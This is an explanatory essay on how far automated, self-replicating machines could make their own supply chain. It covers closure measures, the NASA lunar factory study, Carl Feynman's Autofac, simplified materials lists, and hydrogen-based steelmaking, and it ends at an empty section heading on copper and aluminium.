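# How far machines could make their own supply chain: metals, chips, plastics, rubber and oils

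## What it means for machines to reproduce their own supply chain

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can make a working copy of the whole set. Engineers and mathematicians have discussed such systems since the middle of the twentieth century, first as a problem in the theory of computing and later as a way to build industry on the Moon, where shipping material from Earth is expensive. A robot contains steel, copper, magnets, chips, plastic insulation, rubber seals and grease, each produced by a long series of mines and plants that people run. Robots and automated plants that could make all of these from ore, air, water and energy could multiply without human suppliers. If they couldn't make a few of the items, their numbers would depend on whoever supplied those.

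The closest existing thing to a self-replicating system is the industry of a large country, where factories run by people make the machines for new factories. The *seed* of a self-replicating system is the first set of machines, which ordinary industry makes and from which the rest grows. *Closure* is the share of what a system needs that it makes itself. A household that grows nine of every ten kilograms of food it eats has 90 percent closure in food, by mass. A *vitamin* is a part or material that the system cannot make and must import for each copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give vitamin C as the standard example, because humans reproduce themselves but must get it from food, while most other vertebrates make their own. *Doubling time* is the time a growing system takes to double its number of machines or its output.

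### From von Neumann to the lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machine reproduction, according to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One objection was that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must also describe itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's scheme avoids this regress by using the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. In his informal "kinematic" model, a machine with an arm moves about in a store of loose parts. Following a tape, it picks up and tests parts, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones until it has built a second machine with a blank memory. It then copies the tape into that memory and switches the new machine on. Living cells follow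 much the same order with DNA. Von Neumann later gave a mathematical proof for a more abstract model, a grid of identical cells with 29 possible states each.

The proof shows that a machine can in principle reproduce itself, but it doesn't address how the parts are made. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the kinematic machine is supplied with its parts, which are already fairly complex.

In 1980, during a summer study of about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara, a team sketched a Lunar Manufacturing Facility that would grow from a 100-tonne seed. After landing, the seed would spend a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight, and mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical plant would separate the soil into elements, mainly with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines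 would cast parts, finish them with lasers and assemble them.

| Subsystem of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Canopy of solar cells | 22 |
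| Total | 63 to 146 |

The width of these ranges indicates how rough the design was. The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because it matched the payload of about four Apollo missions. It also assumed, rather than derived, that the seed would make its own mass in components every year. With that doubling time of one year, ten working years yield 512 units and 51,200 tonnes of output a year. The study's higher figure of a million tonnes a year after ten years also assumes that all existing units work together on each new one, so that a hundred units finish the next in a hundredth of a year. That shortens the doubling time to about eight months.

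### Where the 90 to 96 percent comes from

In the lunar factory study, Freitas and Gilbreath attribute the range of 90 to 96 percent closure to earlier work on factories in space that would make other products and would not copy themselves. Freitas and Zachary (1981) do the same in a conference paper on the same design, though writers often credit the lunar factory itself with that range. The missing 4 to 10 percent consisted of light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

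The team's own estimate concerns chemical elements. It rests on an "extraction ratio", the kilograms of soil a plant must process for each kilogram of machine. For a single element *n* the required ratio is

R*ₙ* = O*ₙ* / (E*ₙ* × I*ₙ*)

where O*ₙ* is the element's share of the finished machine, I*ₙ* its share of the soil, and E*ₙ* the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. A plant that processes less soil than R*ₙ* requires gets only a proportionate part of that element. Adding up what it does get, over all elements, gives the closure.

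A factory made from 18 elements reached 100 percent closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. One made from the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s needed 2,984 kilograms. In every factory case the team calculated, closure passed 90 percent at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, because a few common elements make up most of the mass. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest.

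Closure can be high even when a factory is short of copper. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so by the formula above, a machine that was one-thousandth copper would need about 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. A plant that processed only 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine would get less than a fifth of the copper it needed. Its closure would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point and stay above 99.9 percent, even though it would not have enough copper for wire.

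Having the necessary elements is also not enough to make the parts. The study's appendix on chemistry, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, claims that complete self-sufficiency in materials is possible. The appendix on manufacturing, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, makes a more cautious claim. A full demonstration would require an inventory of every screw, spring and washer, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of working hours. They instead argued that it was plausible, using a general list of common machine parts and four processes that could make most of them (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining). The list includes gaskets, seals and hoses, but none of the available materials (aluminium, magnesium, iron, basalt and heat-resistant ceramics) is a rubber.

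### Why one closure figure misleads

Freitas and Gilbreath describe a row of industrial robots in which only the first works, because each of the others lacks one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up as an exact duplicate. Freitas and Merkle accept that this robot has replicated. They argue that any description of replication must name the inputs, and they call the attempt to leave them out the "Fallacy of the Substrate". This robot's inputs are fuses and almost finished robots, so it reproduces none of its own supply chain.

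The NASA team's proposed development programme can be used as a scale for judging such claims. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and then other products as well. Next it would start from metal ingots, bars and sheets, and make the fabricating machines too. In the last phase it would get only ores and soil. Real factories have mostly stayed near the beginning of that scale. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant in which robots helped to make robots, with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three. The plant failed commercially. When Fanuc revived the idea in 1998, its robots could assemble their own kind "given parts", as Freitas and Merkle put it.

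Even with the inputs fixed, the result depends on what one counts. One example is an electric water pump and a workshop that can cast and machine metal and draw copper wire, but cannot make bearings, rubber, plastic or electronics. The figures below are round numbers invented for illustration.

| Parts of the pump | Mass (kg) | Number of parts | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castings, shaft, bolts (made) | 17.0 | 30 | 60 |
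| Copper windings (made) | 2.5 | 6 | 25 |
| Ball bearings (imported) | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Seals and insulation (imported) | 0.15 | 12 | 5 |
| Control board and its components (imported) | 0.05 | 50 | 100 |
| Closure | 97.5% | 36% | 42.5% |

The workshop makes nearly all of the pump by mass, but less than half of it by part count or by value. The choice of what to learn to make next also depends on the measure. Learning to make the control board would raise closure by value to 92.5 percent but hardly change closure by mass. Learning to make seals and insulation would add only 2.5 points by value, although without those 150 grams the pump leaks and its windings short-circuit. None of the three measures includes the cutting fluid that the workshop used up while making the parts.

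Closure by mass is useful for estimating launch costs. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, notes that 96 percent closure would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. But mass is a poor measure of independence from suppliers, because a single missing part can stop the copy. The lunar seed would contain roughly a million parts of about a thousand kinds, based on the appendix's estimate of 0.1 kilograms for a typical part. Importing 4 percent of its mass means importing 4 tonnes, or about 40,000 average parts, for every copy. Imports also grow with the system, so 512 units that each build one copy in a year need 2,048 tonnes of imports that year. If the outside supply stays constant, the system can add only a fixed number of copies a year, however fast its own machines work.

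The NASA team asked whether the system could make each item, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. It also distinguished closure in matter from closure in energy and in information, where closure in information means that the system controls its own processes. A factory that makes all its parts but relies on human operators to direct it has closure in matter and energy but not in information.

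### Two routes to closure

One way to raise closure is to design a compact replicator, which uses few materials and processes, and accept worse parts in exchange. The lunar seed's designers, for example, kept four of the roughly 300 distinct fabrication techniques they estimated industry used. They proposed insulating aluminium wire with spun basalt fibre and using a few standard parts repeatedly. *Sustainable ISRU on the Moon*, a later paper on using lunar resources, likewise puts a small extraction infrastructure first among its objectives. Carl Feynman's Autofac, a proposed small self-copying factory, follows the same approach on Earth.

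The other way is to automate the whole economy. Machines would replace the people, but industry would keep its current materials and the mines, refineries and chemical plants that supply them. No machine would need to copy itself, provided that the machines together could make every machine in the set. Friedman calls the factories of the United States "an existence proof" because as a group they evidently can make more of their own kind. People run those factories, so they show that such a system can make its own materials and parts, but not that it can run without people. The example is also little help in estimating how small such a system could be.

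The two routes compete on size. Each gap in a design calls for another machine, whose own parts may include some that are new to the system. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts converges if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part, and otherwise grows without end. In a simple geometric series, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends with 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and with 10,000 if it is 0.9. When the average is close to one, reducing it slightly makes the list much shorter, which favours the compact route. But a machine with poor bearings or insulation may work slowly and break down often, and so use much of its output to replace itself. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Philip Metzger's plan for lunar industry takes a middle course, beginning with crude machines and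 adding materials in later generations.

### The disagreement over materials

Many people expect metals and semiconductors to be easiest for machines to make on their own. The steps that turn ore into metal parts, using furnaces, moulds and cutting tools, are easy to mechanise, and chip plants are already among the most automated factories. Plastics, rubber and oils mostly start as crude oil or natural gas and pass through refineries and petrochemical plants that depend on one another's products. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit seems to fit this expectation. It made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 percent closure in car parts and assembly, but its rubber came by ship from Brazil.

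Others, such as Friedman, put chips last. He argues that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, which places microelectronics at the "top of everyone's list" of vitamins, the parts that must be supplied from outside. The lunar study's figures for electronics are inconsistent. Its mass table lists the electronics plant at 3 tonnes, in brackets, and excludes it from the low total of 63 tonnes, while the manufacturing appendix gives 7 tonnes.

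The lunar designs are a weak guide to the other half of the dispute because the Moon has so little carbon. The study's soil data give a concentration of 104 parts per million, so making a kilogram of polyethylene, the most common plastic, would take the carbon from nearly nine tonnes of soil. On Earth, carbon is plentiful in oil, gas, plants and air. It is still unclear whether automated plants could turn that carbon into usable plastics, rubber and oils more easily than they could turn sand into working chips, and how far machines could do without those materials or chips.

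## Listing the materials the machines are made of and use up

How far machines could do without plastics, rubber, oils or chips depends on how much of each they contain. The Autofac contains very small amounts. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) describes it as an automated machine shop that weighs 50 kilograms and sits inside a metal shed of about one cubic metre. A robot 30 centimetres tall, with two arms and a mobile base, works among machine tools about a fifth of the normal size. The tools include a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder that also makes ball bearings, an oven for hardening steel, and attachments for winding motors and threading screws. AI software in a distant data centre directs the work over WiFi and asks people for help when it gets stuck.

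To start a copy, someone feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The Autofac builds a second shed against its far end and, by Feynman's estimate, fills it with working machines in about five weeks. The process leaves a can of metal scrap and used lubricant. By weight, the inputs are 92 percent steel and 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid (which cools and lubricates a tool as it cuts). The remaining 2 percent is copper wire, insulation, electronics, rustproof paint, furnace clay, grinding wheels, abrasive powder and tungsten tips for welding.

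Feynman hopes that Autofacs will later build their own steel mill and wind generators. People would then supply only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram per copy, which he says contains all the non-steel parts. A kilogram roughly matches the 2 percent, but adding the lubricant would bring the pack to nearly five. Neither the 60-kilogram package nor the starter pack includes the data centre's computers.

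### Checking the shares against real machines

Feynman scaled these shares from the quantities of material that the US economy uses, rather than counting parts. He thought the result looked reasonable for a box of machine tools. But national totals include the steel in bridges and the oil in car engines, so they are a rough guide to what a machine shop needs.

A bill of materials, which lists what goes into a machine and how much of it, allows a better check. Schischke, Hohwieler and colleagues (2012), in *Energy-Using Product Group Analysis*, compiled several for a European study of the environmental impact of machine tools. Adding up their entries gives these totals:

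| Machine | Weight (kg) | Iron and steel | Plastics and rubber (kg) | Plastics and rubber (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled milling centre | 25,775 | 96% | 70 | 0.3% |
| Manual lathe | 1,000 | 97% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Portable welding set | 140 | at least 72% | 5.2 | 3.7% |
| Table saw | 27 | 55% | 0.6 | 2.2% |

The milling centre's materials match Feynman's shares fairly well. Excluding lubricant, steel makes up 98 percent of the Autofac's inputs, while iron and steel make up 96 percent of the milling centre. But 2 percent for everything else is too little even for a machine of that size, because copper, brass and aluminium alone make up 3.4 percent of the milling centre.

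The gap is probably wider for a machine as small as the Autofac. The table saw has only one motor, but the copper in its motor, cord and switches weighs about 1.2 kilograms, which would use up Feynman's entire allowance for copper, electronics, insulation and the rest. The Autofac needs motors for a mill, a lathe and a two-armed robot. They would be smaller than the saw's, but Feynman notes that motors take up a larger share of a machine as it shrinks. An allowance of 4 or 5 percent would still leave the Autofac mostly steel, but it would double the imports needed for each copy.

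Plastics and rubber also make up roughly ten times as large a share of the small machines as of the milling centre, mainly because of cable sheathing. Two-thirds of the saw's plastic and rubber is in its power cord.

The figures for plastics and rubber in the large machines are probably too low. Schischke and colleagues recorded all 376 kilograms of the milling centre's electrical cabinet as copper and brass, with no circuit boards or cable insulation. The lathe's motor and cabinet weights equal the milling centre's divided by 25.8, so the lathe is not independent evidence. Manufacturers' data on nine other machine tools list no rubber for seven of them, although machines full of oil and coolant need seals. Even if the milling centre's true share of plastics and rubber were four times the reported figure, it would be only about 1 percent.

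"Steel" also covers several materials. The nine machines contain an average of 5.6 tonnes of stainless steel each, though nearly all of it is in two of them. The study treats it as a grade with 18 percent chromium and 8 percent nickel, so the average machine contains about a tonne of chromium and 450 kilograms of nickel. By comparison, it contains only 59 kilograms of plastics and rubber. A plant that can make only plain carbon steel could not supply all the steel these machines need, although their bills of materials consist almost entirely of iron and steel.

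Robots usually contain less steel than machine tools and a wider mix of other materials. *Disposal and Environment*, from the manufacturer Universal Robots, lists the substances in one of the company's small arms: aluminium tubes and joint housings, steel gears with grease, copper wire, rubber sealing rings and plastic lids. *Decommissioning*, a chapter in a manual from another manufacturer, ABB, gives a similar list for a small arm and adds neodymium in the motors and a lithium battery. ABB's *Decommissioning* chapter for a large arm lists a cast-iron base, frame and lower arm, and motor magnets that contain both neodymium and dysprosium, another rare earth metal.

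A humanoid robot contains 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium, 4 to 8 of copper, 4 to 8 of battery metals and 1 to 2 of rare earths, according to *The next commodity battleground* by the commodities consultancy CRU. The rest is steel, plastics and other components. The plastics include PEEK, which withstands heat and wear, and PC-ABS, a blend common in casings, according to Industry Europe's *Trends and outlook for actuators*. *The Humanoid Graveyard*, from the industry website Humanoid Guide, puts the magnets at 3.5 to 4 kilograms per robot. That is consistent with CRU's figure for rare earths, which make up roughly 30 percent of a neodymium magnet's weight.

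*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a $10,000 walking robot with a body of strong aluminium alloys and gears of tool steel, chosen so that it could survive falls. But the paper names the endurance of the cables as a key factor in reliability, because vibration and rubbing against the surroundings tear them.

A machine tool consists of tens of thousands of parts, according to *Simple calculation of the CO2 footprint of a machine tool*, published by the German machine tool builders' association (VDW). A humanoid has 10,000 to 15,000 components, including 1,000 to 3,000 fasteners, according to Humanoid Guide. Feynman hopes to use fewer kinds of part, such as only four sizes of machine screw. That would shorten the list of designs, but the Autofac would still have to make and fit every screw.

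### A shorter list of materials

Feynman's "everything else" weighs little, but paint, clay, abrasives and electronics each need their own process chain. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, tries to reduce the number of different materials. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery goes through the functions that a self-replicating machine on the Moon would need and picks a material for each that machines could extract there.

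The result is about sixteen materials, depending on how one counts the iron alloys. The machines use iron and steel for structures and springs, glass and ceramics for insulation, and nickel and an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy for wiring. Vacuum tubes, in which electrodes control a current inside an evacuated glass bulb, replace chips. Silicones, polymers with a backbone of silicon and oxygen, replace ordinary plastics, rubber and oils. Ellery marks the silicone plastics and oils "to be minimized".

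Ellery also wants to limit the number of chemical processes, kinds of component, manufacturing methods and assembly steps. In his scheme, a few steps prepare the minerals, then a single electrochemical process extracts all the metals. He replaces a large range of components with two, using electric motors for all movement and vacuum tubes for all computing.

These choices make the machines worse, and some of the effects can be calculated. Nickel has about four times the electrical resistance of copper, and the iron-nickel-cobalt alloy nearly thirty times. A motor with nickel windings of the same dimensions, carrying the same current, therefore produces about four times as much heat in them, so it must run at lower power or contain more metal. Vacuum tubes are larger than transistors and use more power, so complex control systems become bulky.

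Ellery's experiments had covered only a small part of the scheme by 2017. His group had run motors with printed cores, but the cores were made of iron particles in plastic, a material he wants to minimise. The group had not yet printed any electronics, although a circuit of two artificial neurons had steered a desktop rover around obstacles. Ellery expects printed motors to perform worse at first than ordinary ones, which have been refined for a century.

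The table below applies the same approach to ordinary machines, function by function. The substitutes for bearings and cutting edges come from Feynman, and the others from Ellery's list.

| Function | Usual material | Proposed simpler material |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Steel, cast iron, aluminium alloys | Cast iron, wrought iron, steel |
| Bearing | Hardened steel balls and rings, with grease | The same, ground on site |
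| Seal | Rubber | Silicone rubber |
| Electrical insulation | Plastic, glass, ceramic | Glass, ceramic, a little silicone plastic |
| Conductor | Copper, aluminium | Nickel, iron-nickel-cobalt alloy |
| Magnet | Neodymium-iron-boron | Electromagnet with a silicon-steel core |
| Cutting edge | Tungsten carbide | Hardened tool steel |
| Computing | Silicon chips on resin circuit boards | Vacuum tubes |
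| Sensing | Semiconductors, piezoelectric ceramics and plastics | Quartz, selenium, light-sensitive vacuum tubes |

Iron and steel can provide the structure, bearings, cutting edges and electromagnet cores. These four parts make up nearly all of a machine tool's weight but perform only four of the nine functions. Polymers usually provide the seals, much of the insulation, the resin in circuit boards and some sensors. Feynman believes that flexible wire insulation is the only part of a machine that has to be plastic.

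Some materials are easy to overlook because the machines need so little of them. The core of a motor, for example, is a stack of thin steel plates that needs lacquer or a similar coating between the plates to stop stray currents from heating the steel.

### What the machines use up

A bill of materials lists what is in a machine when it leaves the factory, so it omits consumables, the materials the machine uses up as it runs. Schischke and colleagues estimate that the milling centre needs 110 kilograms of cooling lubricant, 90 kilograms of lubricating oil, 22.5 kilograms of hydraulic oil and 18 cubic metres of water a year. Over the machine's 12-year life, the lubricants and oils come to about 2.7 tonnes, which is a tenth of the machine's weight and nearly 40 times the weight of its plastics and rubber.

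These estimates are uncertain. For cooling lubricant, one industry association suggested less than 10 litres a year, while another body's figures work out at 200 kilograms. Schischke and colleagues tested their own figure by multiplying it by the 850,000 computer-controlled machine tools in the European Union. The result, 93,500 tonnes, is close to the roughly 100,000 tonnes the EU used each year. Recycling can reduce the need for new oil, especially hydraulic oil, which circulates in a closed system. Cooling lubricant is harder to recover because some escapes as mist and some sticks to the metal chips.

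Other machines use up different materials. By the study's estimate, a 12-tonne laser cutter needs about 25 tonnes of nitrogen a year, twice its own weight, to blow molten metal out of the cut. The nitrogen can be taken from the air, but the system would need a plant to separate and compress it, and that plant has its own seals, valves and lubricants. The laser itself uses another 40 kilograms a year of a purer gas mixture that includes helium.

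Cutting tools also wear out. Catalano studied the production of a high-speed-steel tap, a tool that cuts screw threads inside a hole, and found that most of the energy goes into the manufacturing process. Replacing worn tools therefore takes machine time as well as steel. Feynman would have the Autofac reuse worn steel tools by softening them with heat, cutting a new edge and hardening them again.

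Feynman's shares include cutting fluid, grinding wheels and abrasive powder, which makes his list more complete than most bills of materials, but the amounts come from the same national scaling as the rest. Counting what the machines actually use up would mean following each one through its working life and recording every filter, furnace lining and litre of grease. Even the European study's method uses a fixed value for spare parts, 1 percent of the machine's weight, instead of a count.

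### Whether simpler materials are worth using

Critics of the Autofac object that replacing good materials with simpler ones wastes effort. Manufacturers use moulded plastic cases and carbide cutting edges because both save money compared with steel. They argue that specialists chose such materials with costs in mind, so a simplified version of the existing economy that reverses those choices would get less output from the same inputs.

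Feynman replies that he simplifies to shorten the replication time, not to save money, size or complexity. The Autofac's products must be worth more than its inputs, unlike those of much Soviet industry, which he says turned valuable resources into goods worth less. Among designs that meet that condition, he would choose the one that lets the machines multiply fastest, even if each machine is less efficient.

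A simple model can test both arguments. Suppose a system weighs *M* kilograms and makes *p* kilograms of machinery a day, so that it copies itself in *M*/*p* days. A plant for some better material adds *m* kilograms to what each copy must contain, and raises the output of the whole system by a fraction *g*. The new replication time is

(*M* + *m*) / (*p* × (1 + *g*))

which is shorter than *M*/*p* only if *m*/*M* is less than *g*. The plant is worth adding if it raises output by a larger percentage than it raises the system's weight. This assumes that a kilogram of the new plant takes as long to make as a kilogram of anything else.

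If cutting takes up half of the machines' time and carbide edges cut three times as fast as steel ones, switching to carbide would reduce the time per part by a third and raise output by half. A carbide plant would then be worth adding as long as it weighed less than half as much as the existing system. For the Autofac that limit is 25 kilograms, and a plant that can refine tungsten ore and press and bake the powder is unlikely to be that light. An industry with 10,000 tonnes of machines could add a plant weighing up to 5,000 tonnes, which is probably far more than it would need. Feynman's argument therefore holds for a very small system that must make everything itself, but the critics' argument gets stronger as the system grows.

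The outcome also depends on whether outside suppliers exist. An imported carbide edge adds no plant to the system, so *m* is close to zero and the import shortens the replication time. A bought plastic case does the same if it saves the hours that the mill would spend on a steel one. While people still sell such parts cheaply, buying them often serves Feynman's own aim better. But a plastic case is cheap because refineries and moulding plants already exist and spread their cost over huge numbers of products. For machines that had to build those plants themselves, today's price would be a poor measure of the effort.

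A simpler material does not always shorten the list. High-speed steel, the traditional alternative to carbide, contains tungsten or molybdenum, along with chromium and vanadium. Plain hardened carbon steel needs none of these, but it softens at lower temperatures, so it has to cut more slowly. A designer could also move the machines by oil pressure from one large pump instead of putting a powerful motor on every axis. That would save copper, magnets and power electronics, but the machines would need more oil and more sliding seals.

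## Making metals from ore

Feynman's provisional list of alloys for the Autofac has only three entries: cast iron for machine frames, a neodymium-iron-boron magnet alloy for the motors, and a hardenable tool steel for everything else. All three are mostly iron by weight. A system that made its own metals would therefore produce mainly steel, but it would also need separate mines and plants for the small amounts of other elements.

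### From rock to steel

Steelmaking starts with drilling, blasting and hauling rock. Mills grind the rock to powder, and separators concentrate the iron minerals, using magnets for magnetite and water-based methods for weakly magnetic ores. A pellet plant rolls the concentrate into small balls and bakes them until the grains partly fuse. The next step, reduction, removes the oxygen from the iron oxide. The steelworks then melts or refines the iron, adds alloying elements, casts the liquid steel into blocks and rolls these into rod, bar or plate.

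Most steelworks that start from ore use coke, which is coal baked without air, to remove the ore's oxygen. ArcelorMittal's *How we make steel* (2017) describes a blast furnace in which hot air enters at the bottom, temperatures reach about 2,200°C and the ore turns into molten iron. The iron is brittle because it contains about 4 percent carbon. In another furnace, a lance blows oxygen into the molten iron for about 18 minutes, which burns off carbon, silicon and manganese.

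Coke is both the fuel and the reducing agent, according to the Austrian steelmaker voestalpine. It is also strong enough to support a tall column of ore while gas flows through. The company's Linz works needs 20,000 tonnes of ore a day and about 1.9 million tonnes of coke a year, or roughly a quarter of a tonne of coke per tonne of ore. Its own coking plant makes only 1.3 million tonnes a year. Machines that copied this route would need a coal mine and a large coking plant as well as an iron mine.

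Hydrogen can replace coke in reduction. The miner LKAB, the steelmaker SSAB and the power company Vattenfall tested this at pilot scale in northern Sweden between 2018 and 2024, in a joint project called HYBRIT. HYBRIT's *Fossil-free steel production ready for industrialisation* (2024) describes a shaft furnace in which pellets sink slowly while hot hydrogen rises past them and carries off their oxygen as water vapour. The pellets come out unmelted as porous "sponge iron", with 98 to 99 percent of the iron in metallic form. An electric arc furnace, which heats its charge with a current from graphite electrodes, then melts the sponge iron.

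| | Coke route | Hydrogen route |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing agent | Coke from coal | Hydrogen from water |
| Main source of heat | Coke | Electricity |
| Iron after reduction | Liquid, about 4% carbon | Solid, no carbon |
| Next step | Oxygen burns off carbon | Electric furnace melts the iron; operators add carbon |
| Carbon dioxide per tonne of steel | 2.2 tonnes | Under 0.05 tonnes from fossil sources |

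The hydrogen route needs cleaner ore than a blast furnace does. A blast furnace melts everything put into it, so the leftover rock floats off the iron as slag. In the hydrogen shaft, the rock stays inside the pellets and passes into the electric furnace, which uses electricity to melt it and loses some iron in the extra slag. HYBRIT used pellets made from high-grade magnetite. Feynman's sketch of a steel mill leaves out this ore preparation. He would blow hydrogen through white-hot, iron-rich rock and then separate the metal from the rock it is stuck to.

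### What the hydrogen route uses up

Feynman hadn't worked out how much electricity his mill would take and hoped that it was not too much. The chemistry gives a good estimate. Baking turns magnetite into hematite, Fe₂O₃, so the reaction in the shaft is

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Making a tonne of iron from ore takes about 54 kilograms of hydrogen, based on atomic weights (6 kilograms of hydrogen for every 112 kilograms of iron). An electrolyser, which splits water with an electric current, uses about 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, or 2.8 megawatt-hours per tonne of iron. The rated output of HYBRIT's pilot electrolysers implies 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 3.0 megawatt-hours per tonne. Vogl, Åhman and Nilsson (2018), in *Assessment of hydrogen direct reduction for fossil-free steelmaking*, calculated 3.48 megawatt-hours for a tonne of liquid steel, most of it for hydrogen.

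Making the liquid steel for the 60-kilogram package that becomes one Autofac would therefore take about 210 kilowatt-hours, including about 170 for the hydrogen. Running the parent Autofac at 3 kilowatts for five weeks takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, so making the steel from ore would add less than a tenth to the electricity each copy needs.

Mining and grinding the ore and baking the pellets add to this, though baking needs little fuel because magnetite gives off heat as it turns into hematite. LKAB avoided 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in one year by switching a pellet plant from fossil fuel to bio-oil. The plant made 3.6 million tonnes of pellets that year, which works out to about 14 kilograms avoided per tonne.

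The reaction produces as much water as the electrolyser splits, so a plant can condense the vapour and reuse it. The electrolyser also produces oxygen, which is useful in the melting furnace.

Carbon is harder to eliminate. HYBRIT's operators fed charcoal-like "biocarbon" and oxygen into the electric furnace to make the slag foam, which saves heat and protects the electrodes. In their preferred version, melting a tonne of sponge iron released 42 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which contains about 11 kilograms of carbon. Tool steel also contains carbon, up to about 1 percent and sometimes more. Wood could supply most of the carbon needed, and Feynman suggests making it from carbon dioxide in the air.

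The graphite electrodes are a bigger problem, although by HYBRIT's emission figures they lose only about 1.4 kilograms per tonne of steel. Manufacturers make them from petroleum coke and coal-tar pitch and heat them to nearly 3,000°C. An induction furnace, which heats the metal with a coil, needs no electrodes. But it removes impurities less well, so it needs purer iron.

Hydrogen plants also need either steady power or energy storage. In *Energy system requirements of fossil-free steelmaking using hydrogen direct reduction*, Pimm, Cockerill and Gale (2021) designed a lowest-cost system for a steel industry with 1.3 gigawatts of electrolysers, supplied mainly by wind and solar power. It stored 600 gigawatt-hours of hydrogen, enough to deliver 600 megawatts for six weeks. Getting a fifth of the electricity from plants that can run on demand cut the storage needed to 140 gigawatt-hours. Vogl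 and colleagues point out that a steelworks can also stockpile briquettes of reduced iron. For machines on a windy site, a stockpile of iron would be much simpler to build than a high-pressure gas store, but the electrolysers and shaft furnace would have to be larger to catch up after calm weeks.

No one has yet run the whole route at full scale. HYBRIT reports that it found no new technical obstacles, but its owners have an interest in that conclusion. The company Stegra is building a much larger works in Boden, Sweden, with 740 megawatts of electrolysers (El Español, *Suecia busca liderar la industria del hidrógeno*, 2026). By late 2026 it was unfinished and reportedly at least $2 billion short of funding (SteelOrbis, *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing*). Stegra blamed inflation and the cost of speeding up construction after a slow period. The Swedish government's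 financial adviser began reviewing the company's finances on 27 November (Silva, *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*, 2026).

Electrolysers are still scarce. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) puts installed capacity at just over 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Running continuously, this capacity would make enough hydrogen for about 12 million tonnes of iron a year, equal to less than 1 percent of the world's steel output. To expand hydrogen-based ironmaking quickly, machines would have to build most of their own electrolysers.

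### How small a steelworks can be

Feynman guesses that a batch of molten steel should be at least a cubic metre, because a smaller one loses heat too fast. A cubic metre weighs about 7 tonnes, enough for at least 100 Autofacs. If each Autofac needs a new package once a month and the mill melts five batches a day, one mill can supply 100 × 5 × 30 = 15,000 Autofacs.

The heat a melt holds grows with its volume, while the heat it loses grows with its surface. A 60-kilogram melt has about five times as much surface per kilogram as a 7-tonne one. If each square metre of surface loses 20 kilowatts through the furnace lining and melting takes 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the 7-tonne melt would lose 120 kilowatt-hours in an hour, or 4 percent of the energy needed to melt it. The 60-kilogram melt would lose 5 kilowatt-hours, or about 20 percent.

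That is a poor result for a steel company, but it matters little for an Autofac, which uses 2,500 kilowatt-hours per copy anyway. Foundries routinely melt steel in batches of tens of kilograms, and HYBRIT's trials in a 10-tonne furnace averaged about 2.5 tonnes per melt, so heat loss doesn't rule out a mill much smaller than Feynman's.

A better reason for a large mill is that even the smallest one needs a crusher, a separator, a pellet kiln, an electrolyser, a shaft, a melting furnace and moulds. Each has its own pumps, valves and sensors, which need attention whether the mill makes 60 kilograms a month or 35 tonnes a day. Sharing one mill among thousands of Autofacs spreads that work.

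At 35 tonnes a day, Feynman's mill would need about 79 kilograms of hydrogen an hour. HYBRIT's pilot electrolysers are rated at about 82 kilograms an hour, so a hydrogen plant of the right size already exists. The mill would draw about 5 megawatts, compared with 45 for 15,000 Autofacs. Feynman would start building it when there were about a thousand Autofacs, which would together weigh only 50 tonnes and use less than a tenth of the mill's output. A mill weighing a few hundred tonnes would be much harder for them to build than for 15,000 Autofacs, which would weigh 750 tonnes.

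Small plants can make demanding grades of steel. *Voestalpine Unveils World's First 'Green' Wire Rod at Donawitz Site* (Swann, 2024) reports that in 2024 voestalpine melted hydrogen-reduced iron and scrap in a compact research steelworks and made steel for roller bearings. But the scrap saved some of the work of starting from ore, and the company rolled the steel in its full-size mill. Feynman's Autofacs would roll their own sheet and draw their own wire, so his steel mill would need to make only castings, plates and rods.

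### Copper, aluminium, alloying elements and magnets

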